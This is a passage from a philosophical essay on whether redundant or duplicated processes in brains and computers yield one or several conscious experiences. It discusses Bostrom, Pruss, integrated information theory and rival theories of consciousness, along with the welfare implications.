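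Even with a perfect recording of every neuron, measuring what signals share would not be enough to identify the steps the brain runs. *Transcranial ultrasound stimulation effect in the redundant and synergistic networks* illustrates this with two noisy waves. Their relation was entirely redundant when they had the same rhythm, but became entirely synergistic when one of them sped up enough. The waves came from almost the same formula in both cases, and neither influenced the other.

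Rebbin and colleagues warn against this kind of mistake. They argue that interpretations of synergy and redundancy often go beyond what the statistics can support, and that researchers shouldn't confuse the properties of a statistical model with those of the system it describes. They suggest that synergy goes with integration and redundancy with broadcasting. If they are right, we should expect widespread redundancy from a single process that sends its results all over the brain.

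Shared information is even less helpful for telling duplicates from degeneracy. Kanai and Ma's two circuits, the loop and the row, give the same outputs for the same inputs. An observer who recorded only the outputs would find complete redundancy, just as with two loops. Telling a loop and a row from two loops requires interfering with the circuits. Rebbin and colleagues also call for experiments that use interventions to check what the measures mean. The stimulation that woke the macaques was an intervention, but it changed the state of the whole brain at once. A test for duplicates would have to disable one suspected copy and leave the others running.

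## How many experiences would a redundant system have?

Suppose neuroscientists knew which algorithm was conscious and found two parts of someone's brain that ran it side by side on the same input. They would still have to decide whether the person had one experience or two. Watching the two parts wouldn't settle this, because both would go through the same states at the same times. Philosophers have mostly approached the question through thought experiments about computers, which are easier to copy and divide than brains.

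### Whether identical brains share an experience

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, begins with two whole brains that match atom for atom and are in the same conscious state. He uses "Duplication" for the view that there are two experiences, one for each brain, even though they feel exactly the same. "Unification" is the view that there is only one experience, with two physical bases. This question is separate from how many people there are, since one person might conceivably have two identical experiences at once.

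Bostrom defends Duplication partly on ethical grounds. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain to the world, so concern about suffering gives no reason to avoid making it. The result is worse if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks likely. Random processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Every pain a torturer could cause would already exist, so under Unification torture would never add any.

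His other main argument is about evidence. In a universe that large, some observers are always badly mistaken. If the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, nearly everyone who measures it will get 2.7, but a few will get 3.1 by mistake. We can trust our own reading because mistaken ones are rare. Under Unification, though, each exact experience exists only once, however many brains have it. There are presumably as many possible ways to experience a reading of 3.1 as a reading of 2.7, so mistaken experiences would be as common as accurate ones.

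Someone could keep Unification and avoid both results by counting brains instead of experiences. A torturer would then do wrong by putting another brain in pain, and a rare reading would be one that few brains had. Bostrom expects any such alternative to be less natural than Duplication. Unification would also differ little from Duplication if we counted brains whenever the number mattered, since Bostrom suggests that these consequences are part of what Duplication means.

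Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, defends the opposite view with a thought experiment. Two identical brains lie at either end of an operating table and receive the same stimulation. A scientist swaps a quarter of one for the matching quarter of the other. If one of the brains is yours, you seem to stay where you are. The scientist then swaps the other quarters one at a time, and you seem to stay in place each time. But the result is the same as if the scientist had exchanged the brains whole, in which case you would have moved. Zuboff doubts that how the brains were exchanged could matter so much, and concludes that there was only ever one experience, which occurred in both brains. He compares an experience to a novel, since two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* are still one novel with one Huck.

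Bostrom replies that the swaps raise a question about which brain is which, and that the answer doesn't affect the number of experiences. At every stage there are two working brains and, according to Duplication, two experiences. This seems right, because being unable to tell which of two ships is the original doesn't imply that there is only one ship.

Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, raises a different objection to Unification. Two identical minds might diverge tomorrow, and the number of minds today shouldn't depend on whether they do. But if they are one mind today, both of tomorrow's minds must be that same mind, and therefore the same as each other, despite having different thoughts.

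Despite these problems, a defender of the exact-algorithm view has a reason to like Unification, because it implies that a brain that ran the conscious algorithm three times on the same input would have only one experience. The defender could also restrict Unification to processes in the same body. We could then still cause pain even if the universe were infinite, and nobody's experience would depend on what was happening in a distant galaxy.

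However, the restricted version has trouble with errors. In the creature with three modules and a voter, a module that made an error would no longer match the others. If it remained conscious, the creature would gain a second experience, which would disappear when the module matched the others again. If each module is right 90% of the time, at least one is wrong about 27% of the time. The defender could say that a module isn't conscious while it is making an error, but then even a small error would end an experience.

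### Splitting a computer in two

If two identical brains have two experiences, there should be some point in the process of copying a brain at which the second experience begins. Bostrom looks for that point in a computer. He assumes that a powerful enough digital computer running the right program would have experiences, and imagines one made of copper wires. It simulates both a mind and the world that the mind lives in, so two copies with the same starting point would stay in step indefinitely. He then turns the computer into two by doing the following to each wire:

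1. Signals pass along the wire in the ordinary way.
2. We imagine a flat plane that runs lengthwise through the wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. We put a thin sheet of insulation where the imaginary plane was.
4. We cut through the insulation and move the two halves of the wire far apart.

After we do the same to the memory cells and logic gates, there are two computers. There was one experience at the beginning and, according to Duplication, there are two at the end. Imagining a plane can't create an experience, and the last step only moves apart two computers that were already working separately. Bostrom concludes that the second experience begins when we insert the insulation.

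The insulation doesn't stop any current, because none was crossing the plane, but it changes what would happen in other circumstances. Before, if something had blocked the upper half of the wire, current would have flowed through the lower half instead. Afterwards, each half would keep operating on whatever signals it received, even if the other half received different ones. For Bostrom, the number of minds therefore depends on something like counterfactual dependence, meaning how one part would respond if another part changed. He notes that a theory based on the parts' dispositions gives the same answer.

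This conclusion is awkward for anyone who disliked the "counterfactual eraser", the clamp that would supposedly abolish an experience without ever injecting any current. In this case, a sheet that never blocks anything creates a second experience. A computational functionalist who accepts Chalmers's account of when a system runs a program has less reason to object, because on that account unused responses help determine what the system is computing.

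The example also makes it harder to restrict Unification to a single body. The two halves of the computer are still touching when the second experience begins, so distance doesn't seem to matter. A defender of the restriction would have to say that shared senses and muscles matter instead. Bostrom's example doesn't test this, because each half of the computer simulates its own world.

By Bostrom's standard, the creature's three modules are separate computers, because none of them would respond to a change in another. The two sides of a mouse's premotor cortex correct each other's errors, so they don't meet the standard.

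### Paths that separate and rejoin

Parallel pathways in a brain rarely stay separate throughout. Bostrom's Case 1 deals with partial separation. It starts with an ordinary computer in which an engineer doubles every basic component, such as a logic gate or a memory cell. The signals from each pair merge before reaching the next pair.

Bostrom thinks that this computer has one experience. If one member of a pair stopped working, the computer would still carry out the same computation, and neither the upper nor the lower components form a computer of their own. Only single operations happen twice, such as turning a 1 into a 0, and these are far too simple to support an experience. His answer matches the one that seemed most natural for Lyons and Vanderkulk's tripled components.

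The engineer now lets the two paths run separately for two components before they rejoin, then for three, and so on. Bostrom says that fragments of a second experience begin to appear when a large enough stretch of circuitry stays separate for long enough. His rule is that an added path has its own experience if it is insulated from the original path and would have produced that experience if it had been the only one. If the added path is a copy of the entire computer, the whole experience occurs twice.

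Suppose, purely for illustration, that an experience takes at least a hundred steps and that every component is doubled.

| When the two paths rejoin | Additional experience |
|---|---|
| After every step | None |
| After every 50 steps | None |
| Once, after 150 steps | A brief fragment |
| Never | A complete second stream |

Bostrom regards each fragment as fully duplicated. If the machine experiences red and pain, and only the circuitry for pain has a long enough separate path, there may be two pains and one experience of red. This assumes that the circuitry for pain could produce a pain on its own. Someone who thinks that an experience can exist only as part of a complete conscious state will say that the fragment isn't an experience.

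On the exact-algorithm view, the second experience appears more abruptly. If only the complete algorithm is conscious, an added path that carries out all but one of its steps has no experience, and the second experience begins only when the engineer adds the last component. This is no stranger than what the view already implies about extra steps, but a defender can't use Bostrom's fragments to make the transition gradual.

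Bostrom's rule helps somewhat in judging real brains. Retinal cells that repeat each other's signals wouldn't add an experience, because they share circuitry and feed the same later processes. The same is probably true of scattered spare neurons. Two pathways for repeating a word are harder to judge, since we would need to know whether either could support an experience by itself and how long they run separately before they affect each other. Nobody knows how many steps an experience takes, so we can't say how long the pathways would have to run separately to produce two experiences.

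### Fractions of an experience

In Case 2, Bostrom splits the whole computer at once but uses imperfect insulation. He imagines a device at every component that lets a signal cross with probability *P*. The two halves work as one computer when *P* is 1 and are completely separate when *P* is 0. He asks how many experiences there are when *P* is between 0 and 1.

If the devices settle at random before the program starts and then stay fixed, some stretches of circuitry will be insulated and others won't, and the rule from Case 1 applies to each. The question is harder when the devices keep changing and *P* is high. The halves will normally exchange too many signals to act independently. Very occasionally, though, every device will happen to block its signal throughout the run, and the halves will behave exactly as two separate computers would.

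A system that behaves like two computers by pure luck may not be running the program twice, so it may not have two experiences. Running a program seems to require some reliability, and reliability comes in degrees. Bostrom therefore suggests that the second experience may come in degrees too.

He explains this with a single computer made of unreliable parts. An AND gate, for example, might follow its rule 95% of the time and give a random output the rest of the time. Suppose a calculation uses a hundred such gates and a random output is right half the time. The chance that every gate gives the right output is about 8%, but the chance that no gate malfunctions is only about 0.6%. Most successful runs therefore include at least one gate that malfunctioned but gave the right output by luck.

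According to Bostrom, the computer runs the program if no gate malfunctions, because the gates' dispositions produce the right results. If some gates malfunction but give the right results by luck, the computer only imitates the program. Proponents of the exact-algorithm view can use this difference to distinguish a real run from a lucky one, even though both pass through the same states.

The distinction disappears if a gate has no reliable mechanism that could fail, and chance is part of how it works. Such a gate might give the correct output with probability 0.99 for every possible input. A computer built from these gates certainly runs the program if the probability is 1, and certainly doesn't if the outputs don't depend on the inputs, even if every output happens to be correct. Bostrom considers a run between these extremes in which every gate happens to give the correct output. All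 parts of the computer are equally unreliable, so we can't say that some fragments of the experience occur and others don't. He also finds it implausible that a tiny loss of reliability at some precise point would abolish the entire experience.

He concludes that the amount of experience decreases gradually while its character stays the same. A computer might have 0.85 of a mind, and two partly separated computers might have 1.78. If the amount of pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3, the pain feels no different to the subject. There is less pain only in the sense that there is less when one person suffers than when two people suffer in the same way.

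Bostrom argues only that the amount of experience should vary smoothly with the reliability of the parts, and he gives no formula for these numbers. The 0.85 isn't the chance that a run succeeds, since he is discussing runs that have already succeeded.

If he is right, redundancy at the level of components could increase the amount of experience without adding a second stream. Suppose an engineer replaces each part that works 90% of the time with three such parts and a reliable voter. Each stage as a whole then works 97.2% of the time, so the computer should be closer to having one full experience. Similarly, a person with noisier neurons than someone else might have slightly less of every experience and never be able to tell. This strange consequence might not arise if the conscious algorithm itself includes chance, as Putnam's probabilistic automata do.

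Instead of assigning an unreliable computer a fraction of an experience, one could say that it is indeterminate whether the computer has the experience, just as it may be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Bostrom replies that we could treat fractional numbers as a sharper version of our present concept of a mind. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that fractional experience and indeterminacy are different. On some theories of vagueness, "this system is in pain" can be partly true. But "someone is in pain" is no more true when two people are in pain than when one is, so the number of pains isn't a degree of truth.

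Bostrom and Mogensen both respond to Chalmers's argument in which a surgeon gradually replaces a person's neurons with silicon chips that do the same job. Chalmers thinks it very unlikely that the person's experience would fade without the person noticing. Bostrom suggests that the amount of experience might decrease while its character stayed the same, which would leave nothing to notice. Mogensen objects that Bostrom hasn't explained what happens at the end, because an experience that keeps its full character until its quantity reaches zero still disappears suddenly. A defender of Bostrom could reply that the loss of a vivid experience is less abrupt if hardly any of it was left, but it is hard to understand what "hardly any" of a vivid experience would be.

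In *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue more generally that, on many naturalistic theories, the processes behind consciousness are too complicated for conscious subjects always to come in definite whole numbers. There might be 7/8 of a subject, 1.34 subjects, or something indeterminate between one subject and seventeen. They suggest that whole numbers may be an accident of how vertebrates are built. This conclusion would weaken the argument from redundancy, which assumes that an ordinary brain contains exactly one subject. But it doesn't support the exact-algorithm view, which is supposed to draw a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious systems.

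### Three minds where there should be two

Pruss argues that functionalism can't count minds correctly even when two computers are completely separate. He describes a mind as a set of boxes connected by channels. Each box has states and definite rules for responding to its inputs. Each box also has a broken state, and the system counts as dead if any box is broken. According to functionalism, anything with a matching arrangement of boxes, states and channels is also a mind.

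Suppose there is one mind in the universe and we make a copy of it far away. There should now be two minds. Pruss describes a third system, made by pairing each box in the original with the matching box in the copy. Each double box is in a given state if both halves are in that state, and it is broken if they differ. As long as the original and the copy stay in step, the third system goes through the same states as they do. Functionalism therefore seems to imply that it is a third mind.

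A functionalist could say that one mind can't contain another. But if the original and the copy don't count as minds because they are parts of a larger one, only one mind remains, which is also the wrong number. If instead the larger system doesn't count because it contains smaller minds, Pruss objects, much as Block does with the tiny spaceship crews, that a little conscious person could take over the dull job of one tiny part of his brain and his own thinking would presumably continue.

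Another objection is that the third system is redundant. If a part of the original fails, the matching part of the copy can do its job, so perhaps we should ignore the duplicate parts when we count minds. Pruss replies that the third system has no redundancy. If any part of the original fails, it no longer matches the copy, so a double box is broken and the third system is dead.

This answer works only because Pruss defines the system as broken when its halves fall out of step. Nothing stops working at that point, and nothing signals a fault. The definition resembles the labels that turned a kitchen scale into a supposed test for prime numbers. Pruss's third system is not much like a redundant brain, because a truly redundant system, such as the creature with three modules, keeps going when one of its copies fails.

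Pruss anticipates this kind of complaint and adds a watcher, who would blow up both minds if they ever differed. Any difference between the third system's halves would then destroy it. Since no difference ever occurs, the watcher never does anything, and Pruss thinks it absurd that the watcher's presence could create a mind. If many watchers share the job, one for each pair of boxes, a functionalist must also say what happens to the extra mind when one watcher falls asleep.

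A version with shared senses is closer to the argument from redundancy. Pruss connects the two minds' inputs so that both receive the same input, and their outputs so that their muscles move together. If your eyes and mine were connected like this, he says, we would still be two people, and the connection wouldn't create a third. This gives limited support to the claim that the creature's modules are separate subjects despite sharing a body, because you and I are already two people when the example begins. Someone who started with one animal and found three modules in its head might have the intuition that there is only one subject.

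Suppose we allow Pruss's construction and the creature's three modules never make mistakes. The candidates are then each module, each pair of modules, and the group of all three, which makes seven. With *n* identical modules, there are 2ⁿ − 1 candidates. Requiring an exact match with the conscious algorithm doesn't exclude the pairs and larger groups, because each goes through the same steps when we treat its matching parts as one.

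Pruss also starts with a single electronic mind and turns it into two. An engineer puts a second chip beside each chip, paints one red and the other blue, and doubles all the wires in the same way. The red and blue parts still meet at drops of solder. The engineer then slices these drops one by one until the red and blue circuits touch only where the machine connects to the outside world. Pruss sees no non-arbitrary way to say how many slices it takes to produce two minds.

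Bostrom's Case 1 gives a partial answer, since fragments of the second experience can appear as longer stretches become separate. Pruss rules out this answer because he thinks the additional mind must either think the same sophisticated thoughts as the original or not think at all. Bostrom could reply that this is true only when the separation is complete. Neither can say which slice produces the first fragment.

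Pruss's argument applies only to systems without randomness, as he acknowledges. Suppose a box moves to one state 90% of the time and to another state 10% of the time. Two such boxes working independently would disagree 18% of the time, and the double box would break whenever they did. The original box never breaks, so the third system wouldn't match. Real brains are noisy, so his third mind is unlikely to arise from two ordinary human brains. But a functionalist can't rely on this reply in general without claiming that every possible mind contains some randomness.

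### A computer that runs on water

The slicing problem, a thought experiment by Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, makes the splitting reversible. Their computer uses pipes instead of wires, and a stream of water stands for 1 and an empty pipe for 0. In an AND gate, two streams that arrive together collide and fall into a cup that leads to the output. A single stream misses the cup and goes down a drain. If we swap the output and the drain, the gate computes XOR. Enough of these gates could carry out any computation an ordinary computer can.

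The gates work the same way throughout their depth, so a thin sheet can slide through the entire machine and divide every stream lengthwise. Pressing a button inserts the sheet and turns one computer into two, each with half the water. Food colouring added on one side doesn't reach the other. Pressing the button again removes the sheet and restores the single computer.

According to Duplication, the button creates and destroys a complete experience without changing the amount of matter. With more sheets, the machine could have four experiences, or eight, until the streams became too thin to work. Many people expect the total amount of experience to be related to the amount of physical material or activity. A computational functionalist can reject this expectation, because on that view it doesn't matter how much water a computation uses, just as a small calculator gives the same answers as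 a large one.

Unification avoids the sudden doubling but has difficulties when the halves begin to differ. If any difference creates a second experience, one misplaced drop could create one. If a larger difference is needed, there is still some point at which a tiny change adds an experience. Unification also has an unpleasant consequence for ethics. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are suffering in slightly different ways. Making their states identical would reduce the number of experiences of suffering from three to one, which might seem worthwhile even if we had to make Alice's suffering worse to match the others.

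A theorist could instead tie the amount of experience to a physical quantity, such as the energy in a field, so that each half of the machine would have less experience than the whole. But the theory would then no longer be purely computational.

Spare capacity in living brains provides something similar to a uniform depth through which a sheet could slide, though brains have no such depth. In von Neumann's multiplexing, an engineer could divide every bundle of a hundred lines into two separate bundles of fifty. If the smaller bundles still worked, one machine would become two complete machines without any new parts. Whether a brain's spare neurons amount to a second copy may therefore depend less on their number than on how they are connected. As long as they keep exchanging signals, there is one experience by Bostrom's standard.

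### The welfare of a redundant brain

Suppose two patients report equally severe pain, but the first patient's brain runs the conscious process twice. If there are two experiences and each counts equally, a doctor who can treat only one patient should choose the first. Surgically removing one copy would also halve that patient's pain, or their happiness if they were happy, although they would report no change.

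Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules of Rethink Priorities discuss a more extreme hypothesis in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, which is that parts of a brain have experiences that the person can't access or report. The argument for it is that some parts of a brain would be conscious if they operated in isolation, and that a part that would be conscious in isolation is still conscious as part of a larger system.

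A redundant brain could have a very large number of experiences. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's brain about 220 million. If the number of conscious parts is proportional to the number of neurons, a human has roughly 400 times as many as a chicken. If every part suffers when the whole animal does, relieving a person's pain could be 400 times as important as relieving similar pain in a chicken.

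Even someone who doubts the hypothesis may have to take it seriously when calculating expected value. Suppose we give each of the two premises a probability of 0.2 and assume that the brain otherwise has one subject. The expected number of subjects in a human brain, counting a chicken as one, is then

0.2 × 0.2 × 400 + (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) × 1 ≈ 17.

A human brain would contain 8.6 million parts the size of a small insect's brain, at 10,000 neurons each. If we assign a probability of only 0.05 to each premise and to the claim that parts this small are conscious, the expected number of subjects is still about 1,076.

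Fischer and colleagues give the hypothesis a very low probability. Their most important objection is that, under functionalism, a system needs the right organisation to be conscious, and having as many neurons as an insect doesn't guarantee that. An insect's brain evolved to keep an insect alive, whereas a small group of human neurons evolved to contribute to the behaviour of a whole person, so there is little reason to expect the group to have the organisation that makes an insect conscious, if insects are conscious at all. Additional neurons may simply allow finer distinctions, such as between similar colours.

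This objection is much weaker against true duplicates. If two parts of a brain each ran the conscious algorithm from start to finish, both would have the right organisation by definition. Since both would receive the same input, we would also have good reason to think that both were in pain when the person reported pain. The calculation above only assumes this. But there would be far fewer duplicates, and two or three would double or triple the weight of a person's pain rather than multiply it by hundreds.

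The second premise of the argument is also doubtful by Bostrom's standard, which requires an added path to be insulated from the original. Cerebral hemispheres are the best candidates for conscious parts, but in an ordinary brain they constantly affect each other, so they aren't insulated. The premise may also be uncertain for machines. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, points out that the chips behind AI chatbots often interweave the computations for many conversations. Even if each computation would be conscious in isolation, it isn't clear what to say when they are mixed.

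Overlap makes it hard to add up welfare even if we accept both premises. A person with one hemisphere also relies on the midbrain and other structures that both hemispheres normally share. If each hemisphere formed a subject together with those structures, the two subjects would overlap, and the whole brain might be a third. Reducing Suffering's *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* raises the same difficulty for Block's nation of radio operators. If the whole nation has a mind, the nation without one unimportant member might have another, and it is unclear whether that second mind deserves moral weight of its own. We could count only parts that don't overlap, but it isn't obvious why that rule would give the actual number of subjects.

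Fischer and colleagues advise against acting on the hypothesis for now. Animals would have conscious parts too, so the hypothesis wouldn't necessarily favour spending on people. The estimates they cite suggest that, if human and chicken welfare count equally, campaigns to improve the lives of farmed chickens do at least 5,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities. Even if that figure is ten times too high, the campaigns would still do more good per dollar after multiplying the human benefits by 400. The theories that most favour tiny conscious parts also make it more likely that mites and ants are conscious. Someone could just as easily propose that smaller brains have the most intense feelings because they have fewer resources to moderate them.

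## Can a theory choose one algorithm among many?

A theorist who thinks that a redundant brain has only one experience needs a rule for choosing the process that has it. The theorist must also justify the rule, or it will face Block's objection to Putnam's clause about swarms of bees, that it is just a way of getting rid of counterexamples. Among the leading scientific theories of consciousness, integrated information theory has the most explicit rule.

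### The system with the most integrated information

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from properties that they think every experience must have. One is that an experience is definite. Someone who wakes up in a white bedroom experiences the whole scene in front of them, not just half of it, and not the wall behind their head as well. Albantakis and colleagues infer that the physical basis of an experience must also be definite, consisting of a particular set of units, such as neurons, and no others.

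Many overlapping sets of neurons might otherwise qualify. The exclusion rule keeps only the one with the highest integrated information, written φ, which measures how far a system's causal power over itself depends on its acting as a whole. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, set out the procedure:

1. Take a set of units and hold everything outside it fixed.
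2. Find the past state and the future state that the set's present state specifies most strongly.
3. Consider every way of cutting the set into parts, and find the weakest link. This is the cut that does the least damage, relative to the most that a cut of that kind could do. The information lost at this cut is the set's φ.
4. Compare all the sets. The one with the highest φ is a "complex", which means that it is conscious, and any set that overlaps it is not. Then repeat the comparison with the sets that are left.

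Marshall and colleagues apply this rule to a simulated network of eight units and find three complexes: a single unit with a strong connection to itself (φ = 0.49), a cluster of five units (0.12) and a pair (0.06). The rule excludes smaller groups within the cluster, as well as the cluster with an outside unit added, because they have a lower φ than the cluster itself. The pair doesn't overlap with the cluster, so the rule doesn't exclude it, even though its φ is only half the cluster's.

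The rule therefore deals well with the person standing in a river. The combination of person and river overlaps the person's brain and is presumably much less integrated, so it has no experience. The rule can also choose between a brain and the same brain minus one atom, as long as their values of φ differ. The exact-algorithm view could not make that choice.

Integrated information theory does not choose one algorithm when the duplicates are separate. In the creature with three modules and a voter, the voter receives signals from the modules but sends none back. Cutting the creature in that direction therefore changes nothing, so φ for the whole creature is zero. Each module may still be a complex if its own parts affect each other in both directions. The modules have no parts in common, so none of them excludes the others, and if all three are complexes, the creature has at least three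 experiences.

Under the procedure that Marshall and colleagues describe, two overlapping systems that tie exactly for the highest φ exclude each other, so neither is conscious. In a brain with perfectly matched hemispheres, for example, the left hemisphere plus the brainstem could tie with the right hemisphere plus the brainstem. The search would then continue among the remaining candidates, such as each hemisphere without the brainstem. If one extra connection gave the left hemisphere plus the brainstem a slightly higher φ, that system would become conscious.

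Ties can also arise between levels of description. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) points out that if descriptions in terms of neurons and of whole lobes had equally high values of φ, the exclusion rule couldn't determine which was the level of the experience. A defender of the coarser-grain reply could use φ to choose a grain only if one grain had a higher value than all the others.

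### Copies inside a system

Redundancy within a system tends to reduce the information it can integrate. Marshall and colleagues show this with networks of four units, each either on or off. The table gives the number of bits of information that the network's present state specifies about its past and future.

| Network | About its past | About its future |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit follows its own rule | 4 | 4 |
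| One unit is unreliable | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| One unit follows the same rule as another | 1.5 | 3 |

In the first network, each of the 16 possible states leads to a different state, so the present state picks out one past and one future from 16, which is 4 bits each way. When one unit duplicates another, the two always match after a step, and only eight states can follow. Picking out one of eight is 3 bits. But two different past states could have led to the present one, so the measure multiplies the 3 bits by ½. (Marshall and colleagues call this "degeneracy", by which they mean that several states lead to the same state, not that different structures do the same job.)

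The example doesn't show that a complex always leaves out its redundant parts. Because the networks are the same size, comparing them shows only that φ is lower when a duplicate takes the place of a unit with its own rule, not that removing the duplicate would raise φ.

Two copies of a process are also more likely to count as separate systems if they interact weakly. Four evenly connected units kept 48% of their information as φ, but two tightly connected pairs with weak links between them kept only 21%. Bostrom similarly holds that a second experience requires insulation, but φ gives an exact point at which one system becomes two.

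Finding that point in a brain is harder. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, notes that exact calculations are feasible only for systems of up to about a dozen units. He gets round this limit with a proof about units arranged in a ring. Each unit looks at three units, itself and the next two clockwise, and switches on if an odd number of them are on. If the ring has at least eight units and their number isn't a multiple of three, the whole ring has a higher φ than any part of it. A ring of 20 units contains over a million possible sets of units, and the exclusion rule selects only the set containing all 20.

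The units all follow the same rule, but each responds to a different trio, and every state of the ring leads to a different next state. The ring is therefore not redundant in the way that Marshall and colleagues' third network is.

The theory uses a separate quantity, Φ, to measure how much experience a complex has. Mayeux proves that when every unit is on, Φ is more than 26 million for a ring of 20 units and at least 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ for a ring of 40. Mayeux takes no position on whether the theory is true, but if it is, a small and very simple device could have an enormous amount of experience, which is hard to believe. Someone who adopts the theory to avoid surplus minds in the brain therefore has to accept minds in such devices.

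### Whether being the maximum matters

Percy argues that the exclusion rule avoids the boundary problem but gives up causal relevance. A system's parts affect each other in the same way whether or not some overlapping system has a higher φ. Being the maximum therefore has no effects beyond those the parts already have. Percy also notes the uncomfortable implication that our experiences would disappear if some larger system that includes us, perhaps even the universe, had a higher φ than our brains.

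Albantakis and colleagues defend the rule with a "principle of maximal existence", according to which "what exists is what exists the most". On their theory, to exist physically is to have causal power, and an experience is identical to the causal structure of a complex. They could therefore reply to Percy that the structure produces the effects, and that being the maximum only qualifies it as a single thing.

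This is a reasonable answer about the system with the highest φ, but a less convincing one about the systems it excludes. Suppose the two hemispheres of a brain are separate complexes, and a few new fibres raise φ for the whole brain just above φ for either hemisphere. Each hemisphere may work almost as before, yet it no longer has an experience of its own. Cutter's complaint about Sider's rule seems to apply here too, because it would be strange if a hemisphere's agony ended merely when it became part of something slightly more integrated.

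The principle also doesn't follow from the observation that experience is definite. If two overlapping systems each had a definite experience, neither would experience anything vague or have the other's experience. Albantakis and colleagues describe the step from the properties of experience to the physical requirements as an inference to a good explanation, not a deduction, so the rule depends on how well the theory explains the evidence overall. Earlier versions of the theory allowed complexes to overlap, according to *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*.

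### The unfolding argument

Under integrated information theory, no algorithm is conscious, so the question of which one is conscious does not arise. In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, proponents of five theories explain their views, and the summary of this theory describes an experience as a cause-effect structure and "not a computation". Two processes that reach the same result in different ways could both be conscious, and could have different experiences, if each was a complex.

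In Kanai and Ma's row, the later cells never affect the earlier ones, so the row as a whole has a φ of zero. Their loop may have a positive φ, even though the two circuits give the same outputs.

*The unfolding argument* uses such pairs to argue against theories that identify consciousness with causal structure, and it includes integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory among them.

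1. For a network with feedback, one can build a network without feedback that has the same input-output behaviour, by laying out its steps in a row.
2. According to these theories, the network without feedback is never conscious.
3. Scientists judge whether a person is conscious from what the person says and does, which are outputs.
4. The two networks would say and do the same things, so their behaviour can't show that only one of them is conscious.

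If we treat reports as good evidence of experience in both networks, the theories are false, because the network without feedback reports experiences too. If we instead dismiss its reports, no behavioural test could support the claim that it isn't conscious, and the theories fall outside science. Interfering with the networks' cells would show only that their structures differ, which everyone already accepts.

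The theory's supporters accept that the two networks could behave in the same way. As Lopez and Montemayor (2025) report in *The Integrated Information Theory Needs Attention*, these supporters hold that systems can share input-output functions but differ in internal causal structure, and that only the structure matters for consciousness. By itself, this restates the view under attack. A better reply draws on the method of Albantakis and colleagues, who want to explain human experience first, including why it fades in dreamless sleep while the brain stays active, and then extrapolate to other systems. The theory can fail such tests on human brains, so it is at least partly testable. But a rival theory could explain the same human evidence and imply that the row is conscious, and it is hard to see what would decide between them.

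An unfolded brain would also be impractically large. If a brain took one step every hundredth of a second, an unfolded version that matched it for a day would need over eight million copies of the network. This doesn't refute the argument, which is about what is possible in principle, but a real brain is very unlikely to contain both a large process with feedback and an unfolded version of it. If brains reach the same result by different processes, those processes probably differ in other ways.

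The exact-algorithm view faces much the same objection. It also implies that a system that behaves identically to a conscious one isn't conscious if it takes different steps, so its defenders can't use the unfolding argument against integrated information theory without endangering their own position.

### Workspaces, feedback and monitoring

In Mudrik and colleagues' comparison, proponents of global workspace, recurrent processing and higher-order theories all describe their views as functionalist. Redundancy is therefore a more direct problem for these theories, because two parts of a brain might both perform the function that each one connects with consciousness.

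In Stanislas Dehaene's account of global workspace theory, the workspace is a widely distributed network of neurons with long fibres in the parietal and prefrontal cortex. When a stimulus becomes conscious, activity in this network suddenly increases. Some of its neurons amplify the selected information and send it across the brain, while neurons that represent alternatives are inhibited. Dehaene calls the network "redundant", but he seems to mean that one workspace has many neurons, not that there are several workspaces. Redundant signals elsewhere in the brain are no better evidence of a second workspace, because a broadcast produces copies of the same information, as with Luppi and colleagues' broadcasters.

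Whether one brain could contain two complete workspaces depends on what "global" means. If two networks sent information to all the same parts of the brain, they would compete to control those parts, and we would naturally treat them as one workspace. If each served its own half of the brain, we could call neither global, or call each global within its own half. The theory would need to specify how much of a brain a broadcast has to reach.

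According to Mudrik and colleagues, one finding that would challenge global workspace theory is that people experience two incompatible contents at the same moment. Testing for this wouldn't detect duplicate workspaces. Two workspaces with the same content wouldn't conflict, and even if their contents differed, each subject would experience only one of them, and the person would report only the content of the workspace that controlled speech.

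Recurrent processing theory allows duplicates more easily. According to its proponent Victor Lamme, the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious, though it can extract features as complex as faces. Conscious vision begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones and the areas interact. Lamme holds that this interaction is enough for experience, even without attention, thought or the ability to report it. A second set of interacting visual areas could then have an experience that the person never mentioned. The theory links these interactions to the way we perceive features as organised wholes, which is a reason to group some feedback loops together. But many loops are active at once, and the theory's link to perceptual organisation doesn't determine when two groups of loops are two experiences.

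It is also unclear whether the unfolding argument applies to Lamme's version. The comparison classifies his view as functionalism and adds that the relevant functions "happen to be mediated by recurrent interactions in most brains". If those functions are what matter, a system that performs them without feedback could in principle be conscious.

Higher-order theories come closest to a rule for choosing between two processes that do the same job. On these theories, a perceptual state is unconscious unless a higher-order state accompanies it. Suppose two pathways both represent a red apple, but the brain monitors only one. A higher-order theorist can say that only the monitored pathway contributes to experience. This choice isn't arbitrary, because on these theories consciousness requires monitoring.

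The difficulty returns if there are two monitors. Stephen Fleming distinguishes lean versions of these theories, in which the higher-order state only indicates how reliable a perception is, from versions in which it represents the perception's content again. If two monitors follow the same pathway, a theorist who favours a lean version might count one experience with two assessments of its reliability. Someone who thinks the experience takes its content from the higher-order state has more reason to count two experiences. Nobody can count the monitors in a brain until proponents translate the distinction between higher-order and first-order states into neural and computational terms, which they acknowledge they still have to do.

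### Dedicated hardware

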